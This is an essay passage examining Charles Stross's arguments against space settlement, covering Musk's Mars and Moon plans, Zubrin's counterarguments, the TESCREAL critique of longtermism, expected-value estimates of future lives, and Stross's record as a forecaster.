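Musk said in 2016 that Mars would probably have a direct democracy, in which people vote on laws themselves. Elections would help less if SpaceX owned the ships, the power plant and the air supply, as an employer owns the houses in a company town. Zubrin answers such worries by arguing that Mars would have many cities competing for immigrants, and that people would avoid the oppressive ones. Such competition might restrain a government that needs newcomers, but Musk's plan begins with one city, and competition would do little for residents who could not afford to move.

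### Stross on Musk's money and motives

Stross has been fairly perceptive about Musk's business. In *Fossil fuels are dead (and here's why)* (2021), he predicted that Musk would make Starship profitable by launching solar power satellites, the business that O'Neill had hoped would pay for his colonies. He calculated from the International Space Station's solar arrays that a 100-tonne payload could generate about 6 megawatts.

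He then considered launching only the thin photovoltaic film, at 50 grams per square metre, and calculated that it would cover 20 million square metres and produce 2 gigawatts. Both figures are ten times too high, because 100 tonnes of film would cover 2 million square metres and, at his 100 watts per square metre, produce 200 megawatts. He also relied on Musk's forecast of $2 million a launch, or $20 a kilogram, which is a tenth of the price projected for the mid-2030s in the model cited earlier.

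So far the money has come from satellite internet rather than solar power satellites. SpaceX's Starlink service brings in more than two-thirds of the company's revenue and earned $1.2 billion in a recent quarter, while the space and AI divisions lost money, according to Fortune (2026). Stross was right that Musk would earn his money from customers on Earth. Stross may yet be partly right about solar power too, because SpaceX now plans data centres that would use the electricity in orbit instead of beaming it down.

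Stross's argument about motives is weaker. In *The pivot*, an October 2025 blog post mostly about the end of fossil fuels, he complains that near-trillionaires want to settle space so that they can "secede from the rest of the human species". He doesn't name Musk, though few other people fit the description, and he gives no evidence for this motive.

SpaceX's terms of service for Starlink have described Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority. This shows a wish for independence, but a contract with internet customers cannot override the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

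World of Weird Things' *Musk’s fear of “woke A.I.” might have killed his Martian dreams* (2025) repeats hearsay, apparently from the investor Peter Thiel, that Musk lost faith in Mars as a libertarian refuge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supposedly convinced him that AI would follow him there.

The plan for a million people fits SpaceX's stated motive of avoiding extinction better than it fits a hideout for the rich, which would not need so many. By Stross's own reckoning, a small group of billionaires could not secede, because they would depend on the people they left behind for chips and medicines.

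### The case for going, and for waiting

Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, reach conclusions close to Stross's in *A City on Mars* (2023). Doctorow (2024), in *Kelly and Zach Weinersmith's "A City On Mars"*, sums up their case: life in space is miserable and "grotesquely expensive", and produces little useful science. The Weinersmiths pay more attention than Stross to law and war, and worry that a scramble for territory in space could cause conflict on Earth. They would rather wait for better biology, technology and law, and then send a large population at once. *Insufficient Data* also identifies starting small as the problem.

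Dale Skran (2024), in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, finds books against settlement encouraging. He says great social movements are first ignored, then laughed at, then fought, and then win, and he thanks the critics for bringing settlement to the third stage. But many movements have met opposition and failed, so opposition is weak evidence that settling Mars will succeed.

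Zubrin has a better argument. An aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society, he proposed in *The Case for Mars* (1996) that crews should make their fuel from the Martian atmosphere, which is mostly carbon dioxide. Hydrogen from Earth reacts with it to give methane and water:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O.

Splitting the water yields oxygen and returns half the hydrogen for reuse. With some extra oxygen from carbon dioxide, six tonnes of hydrogen become 108 tonnes of propellant. The chemistry is well established, Starship burns methane and oxygen, and an experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover has made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air. So Zubrin is right that settlers don't have to bring everything with them. But propellant and oxygen are simple molecules, and Stross's argument is about products that take thousands of specialists to make.

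Zubrin also answers the objection that Mars would have nothing to sell. He expects a labour shortage to make Martians inventive, and they could license their inventions to Earth without paying for freight. Shalizi allows for something similar, though he was thinking of science and entertainment.

Even if the city made 99% of its own food, clothes and toilet supplies, shipping in the rest for a million people would cost $13 billion a year at $1,000 a kilogram. To cover that, residents would have to earn about 30 times as much per person from foreign licences as Americans do.

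### The turn to the Moon

Musk changed his plan because chances to fly to Mars come only once every 26 months, and he did not say that Stross had persuaded him. The decision still supports Stross's point that distance matters a great deal for people who depend on supplies. On the Moon, a broken part can be replaced within days, and engineers can try a new design several times a year.

The population argument also applies to a lunar city, which would need as many specialists as a Martian one. The Moon also has fewer useful resources. There is ice near its south pole, along with ridges that get almost constant sunlight, but carbon and nitrogen are scarce. A lunar city might survive an asteroid that devastated the Earth, but only if its people could already live without supplies from Earth.

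The Moon could make more difference to Stross's claim that colonies will never pay. Musk wants lunar factories to build AI satellites and launch them with an electromagnetic launcher. If those factories could make the satellites more cheaply than factories on Earth, the Moon would have an export. Robots might do most of the work. The flight home takes days, so their human supervisors could rotate every few weeks, as oil platform crews do.

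## How does he connect space settlement with longtermism and other techno-utopian projects?

In 2007 Stross called the motives for colonizing space quasi-religious. Sixteen years later he put a name to the religion and gave it a history, in a talk in Stuttgart titled "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". He also wrote a shorter version, Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...*

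The talk's title comes from a joke the writer Alex Blechman posted in 2021. In the joke, an author invents the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a technology company announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Stross thinks Silicon Valley works much like this. Its billionaires read science fiction in their teens, and a handful of them now have over half a trillion dollars to spend on making it real. Musk wants Mars, and Jeff Bezos prefers giant orbital habitats like those proposed in the 1970s. Peter Thiel funds research into AI and longer lives. Mark Zuckerberg spent $10 billion on a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

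In a passage reprinted in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), Stross complains that such men build space programmes and chase "their own personal immortality" while public infrastructure rots. He offered "a heartfelt apology" for his own part in their rise, a line Ben Werdmuller highlighted in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023).

Musk has since confirmed part of the story, telling Pentagon leaders in January 2026, "We want to make Star Trek real," according to Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026). But *Star Trek* shows a society that has ended poverty, so it isn't a warning. The Iain M. Banks novels from which Musk takes names for his landing barges also describe what Stross calls a socialist utopia. Musk seems to have taken the spaceships from these stories without their politics.

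*In defense of science fiction*, a reply by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, accepts that readers can turn a warning into a guide. Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* to expose the excesses of bond trading, and fans asked him how to get into the business. Smith complains that Stross then veers into a different argument, that the fiction carried bad politics all along.

### The ancestry of the idea

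Stross begins that argument with Hugo Gernsback, who launched the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926. Stross says Gernsback's kind of story combined the American dream of business success with a faith in technical fixes and some "frontier colonialism". John W. Campbell edited a rival magazine from 1937 to 1971 and promoted Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov. Stross calls Campbell a racist, a sexist and a red-baiter. He also includes the novelist Ayn Rand, who thought unregulated capitalism was the only acceptable social system.

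The other source of these ideas is Russian. Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that the living had a duty to resurrect everyone who had ever died, as The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks* explains. His disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky dreamed of colonies on other worlds and derived the rocket equation, which gives the amount of propellant a rocket needs. A craze for spaceflight followed, and Palladium's *A New Cosmist Moment* counts more than two dozen Soviet monographs on the subject between 1923 and 1932, compared with two in the United States.

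In *Enchanted Biopolitics*, Genovese also argues that Fyodorov's ideas motivate much of today's technological capitalism. The early links are well supported, but Stross does not show how the ideas got from Moscow to California. He points to similar themes in science fiction, but people can come up with immortality and space travel independently. He also leaves out left-wing thinkers such as J. D. Bernal, a British communist who proposed spherical space habitats in 1929, long before O'Neill. Tsiolkovsky's beliefs about the dead also have no bearing on whether the rocket equation is correct, which it is.

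Stross is more reliable on recent history, which he saw firsthand. In AFP's *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross’ dark take on Silicon Valley ‘religion’*, he recalls the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed self-improving AI, cryonics and space colonies and had "a strong libertarian bent". He used their ideas in *Accelerando*.

### TESCREAL and its critics

Stross calls the ideology TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements. He takes the term from Timnit Gebru, former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival. The definitions below draw on Scientific American and on a critical essay, Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*.

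| Movement | Central idea | Place of space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Extend human abilities and lifespans | Optional |
| Extropianism | Settle space and create many kinds of posthuman mind | A core aim |
| Singularitarianism | People will soon create superhuman AI | A possible result |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism | A core aim |
| Rationalism | Learn to reason and decide better | None |
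| Effective altruism | Use evidence to do the most good | None |
| Longtermism | Give great weight to effects on the far future | Makes the future larger |

Stross calls space settlement, longtermism and related techno-utopian projects, taken together, "essentially a theological program". It promises eternal life and a destiny among the stars, and he thinks it gives billionaires an excuse to enrich themselves. He told AFP that it is what happens when bright former Christians with an interest in technology "reinvent religion".

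Stross has been writing a novel against this techno-utopianism, *Ghost Engine*, since 2015. It has no superintelligent AI or uploaded minds, though humanity has spread between the stars using one piece of invented "magictech". He told AFP about a story in which people fight holy wars over who will make the rules in an uploaded heaven that nobody has built. *Ghost Engine* remains unpublished, and Stross said in a January 2026 blog post, *The Regicide Report*, that he was planning yet another rewrite of it (Stross, 2026).

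Torres, who used to believe in the ideas the acronym covers, calls them "overlapping ideologies" in an interview for Midlane's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025). In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres defended the acronym as a way to discuss a cluster of movements with long names. The movements also share people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom posted to the Extropians list in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and then wrote one of longtermism's founding papers.

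James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the label works like a conspiracy theory. They said it groups together people who disagree and ignores a long tradition of socialist futurism. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, which Stross cites as an example, supports their objection because it lists "existential risk", a central concern of longtermists, among the ideas Andreessen considers his enemy. Effective altruists also give large sums for malaria nets, which is hard to reconcile with Stross's claim that they discount present suffering.

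The label fits Musk better than it fits the movements. He has long warned that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer's main system. In October 2026 he said that this could count as success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). He still worries about AI safety, but he has himself linked space settlement to machine intelligence.

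### SpaceX as a slow AI

Stross (2017) had earlier explained Musk's companies without appealing to ideology. *Dude, you broke the future!* describes corporations as "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals while replacing the people inside them.

Stross borrowed the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which improves itself until it has turned all the metal in the solar system into them. He remarked that Musk feared such machines while running several. He said that Tesla is a battery maximizer and that "SpaceX is an orbital payload maximizer", which cuts the price of launches to sell more of them. Underlying these aims is every company's need to earn revenue to survive.

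If SpaceX maximizes payload and revenue, as this theory holds, it should fill Earth orbit with satellites and neglect Mars, where there are no customers. If it is driven by a quasi-religion, as the later theory holds, it should go to Mars anyway. Its record so far seems to fit the first theory better, since its money comes from Starlink and it has put off the Martian city in favour of the Moon.

Stross allowed that a chief executive can bend a company to personal wishes "to some extent", but said that companies remove executives who damage them. Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes, so he is hard to remove. He can probably direct this slow AI to spend its satellite profits on Mars if he wants to.

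### What longtermists say they believe

In the Stuttgart talk, Stross defined longtermism as the belief that "we should discount short-term harms to real existing human beings" if this helps humanity colonize the universe. He gave climate change as an example of such a harm. According to Stross, longtermists reason that trillions of people who don't exist yet outweigh today's poor.

Longtermists describe their view more mildly. Asterisk defines longtermism as the belief that effects on the long-term future are one of the most important considerations in ethics. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill calls improving that future a key moral priority of our time. Neither definition mentions space. MacAskill also treats clean energy as a model longtermist cause because it helps people now as well as later.

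Stross's version is closer to *strong* longtermism, which MacAskill and Hilary Greaves defend in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that far-future effects matter most in the most important decisions we face today. In a 2019 draft, they wrote that people evaluating actions can often ignore, at least at first, all effects in the next 100 or even 1,000 years, but they dropped that sentence from the 2021 version. Stross therefore has some basis for the first half of his definition, but he treats space colonization as the goal rather than a possible consequence.

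Musk helped to blur the difference in August 2022, when he recommended MacAskill's book on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy". His approval of longtermism doesn't commit longtermists to supporting his city.

### Can extinction matter if nobody is left?

In 2007, Stross replied to the backup argument that the end of the species cannot matter to people who are already dead. The ancient philosopher Epicurus said much the same about any death, and the reply has some force against appeals to self-interest.

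Longtermists make a different argument. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second prevents all the lives that would have followed. On this view, the absence of those lives is a loss even if nobody survives to regret it.

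Stross could reply that nobody is harmed by never being born. Many philosophers agree that we should make people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. This is a serious position, and a better defence than his complaint that future people "don't actually exist yet". That complaint also applies to most victims of climate change in 2150, and he cares about them. He needs to distinguish people who will exist whatever we do from people who will exist only if humanity survives.

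In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster loses at least 10¹⁴ potential human lives. He still concluded that preventing extinction matters more than settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

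Bostrom's argument supports building a colony soon only if the colony is a good way to reduce risk. Stross wanted to deal with the comet before building a lifeboat, and a longtermist with a limited budget might agree. The Practical Ethics post on becoming multi-planetary responds to another worry, raised in The Economist in 2016, that a backup treats the Earth as expendable. A backup need not imply this, just as owning a fire extinguisher doesn't make a house expendable. The more important question is whether the same money would buy more safety on Earth, for instance through vaccines or well-stocked shelters.

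### Longtermism without space

Figures from Greaves and MacAskill give a rough idea of how much of longtermism would be left if Stross is right and people never settle other worlds. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives a century, the future holds 10¹⁴ lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ lives, an average over many possible futures, including ones with settled galaxies and digital minds, but it can stand in here for a future in which settlement succeeds.

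If p is the probability of settlement, the expected number of future lives is roughly

10¹⁴ + p × 10²⁴.

The second term is larger whenever p is above 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Stross has never claimed to be nearly that certain, and he left the question open when he talked to Beckstead. Even if he put the chance at one in a million, settlement would account for nearly all the expected lives.

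That result is a reason to distrust the method. If a 10⁻¹⁰ chance can outweigh everything likely to happen on Earth, anyone can justify a project by promising a large enough benefit. Philosophers call this fanaticism. On these figures, a programme that raised the chance of settlement by 10⁻²⁰ would be worth 10,000 lives, yet no evidence could show whether it raised the chance by that much or lowered it.

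Ignoring very small probabilities also causes problems. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that a theory that avoids fanaticism either sometimes requires turning down enormous gains to avoid a minute extra risk, or ranks options inconsistently. So the objection is a good reason to distrust the arithmetic, but nobody has found an alternative without problems of its own.

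The more practical test is what happens to longtermist priorities if the space term is zero. Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate that $250 billion spent on protection against pandemics would cut the risk of human extinction from them this century by 1% of its value, from a starting point of about one in 22,000. If the benefit is proportional to the spending, $100 lowers the probability of extinction by

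(100 ÷ 250 billion) × 0.01 × (1 ÷ 22,000) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.

With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, that is worth about 180 million lives. Without space settlement, the number at stake falls to 10¹⁴, and it is worth only 0.018 lives. Spending $100 on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives, at roughly $4,000 per life. The case for protecting the far future therefore goes from overwhelming to slightly weaker than the case for malaria nets if space settlement is excluded.

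Small changes in the assumptions would reverse it again. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another 500 million years, and ten billion lives a century for that long comes to 5 × 10¹⁶. The same $100 would then be worth nine lives. A higher risk of extinction would also raise that number, and many people who study engineered diseases or AI put the risk well above one in 22,000. Stross's doubts about space therefore remove longtermism's largest numbers and leave a more ordinary argument about the size of the risks.

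Part of that argument doesn't depend on future generations or space colonies. Extinction would kill about eight billion people alive today. If the chance of extinction is one in 1,000, eliminating that risk would save eight million of them on average.

### Stross as a forecaster

Stross says that prediction isn't his job. Science fiction writers are entertainers, he said in the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), and "sometimes we hit the target by accident". But his doubts about space settlement are still a forecast, so his record on other technologies is relevant.

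In the 2017 talk, he said that when he wrote fiction set ten years ahead, he assumed about 90% of that world already existed, 9% followed from visible trends, and 1% was a complete surprise. He thought the proportions had shifted to 80, 15 and 5. His examples for 2027 included fast 5G phone networks and satellite data for anyone who would pay, and both have arrived. He also told the book club that his novel *Rule 34* was a near miss at predicting a world full of language models, because it features AI that isn't sentient but plays an alarming part in human relationships.

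His record on renewable energy is worse. In October 2025 he admitted that he had been "wrong repeatedly in the past decade" about it. He had thought that renewable electricity couldn't be shipped like petrol, and that countries near the equator would get most of the benefit. Then solar panels became so cheap that even cloudy Germany could use them to displace coal. According to the prices Stross gives, panels fell from $96 a watt in the mid-1970s to 62 cents by the end of 2012, so most of the fall happened before the decade he was referring to.

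Stross's larger mistake is about AI. In December 2025 he wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "are not intelligent" and called them "autocomplete on steroids". He cited a study by the research organisation METR in which programmers who used AI took 19% longer to do their work. The study covered 16 experienced developers using tools from early 2025, which were already out of date when he wrote.

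Less than a year later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with the company's language model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Finding it took more than completing sentences, so Stross's earlier judgement of language models' abilities was wrong. In August 2026 he was still describing them as "word-association mechanisms with no embodiment", in a post quoted by *August 2026 AI links* (2026), but he was arguing there that they aren't sentient, which a proof cannot settle.

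Both mistakes concern technologies that improve as companies make more of them or train larger ones. Rockets may belong in the same group, and he has probably been too pessimistic about their price. His low opinion of AI matters more, because he told Beckstead that AI was one of two technologies that could make settlement possible. Anyone using Stross as a guide should therefore consider machines in space more likely to succeed than he does. This adjustment doesn't extend to human bodies, because researchers can train a new model in months but would have to follow a child to adulthood to learn whether one can grow up healthy in Martian gravity.
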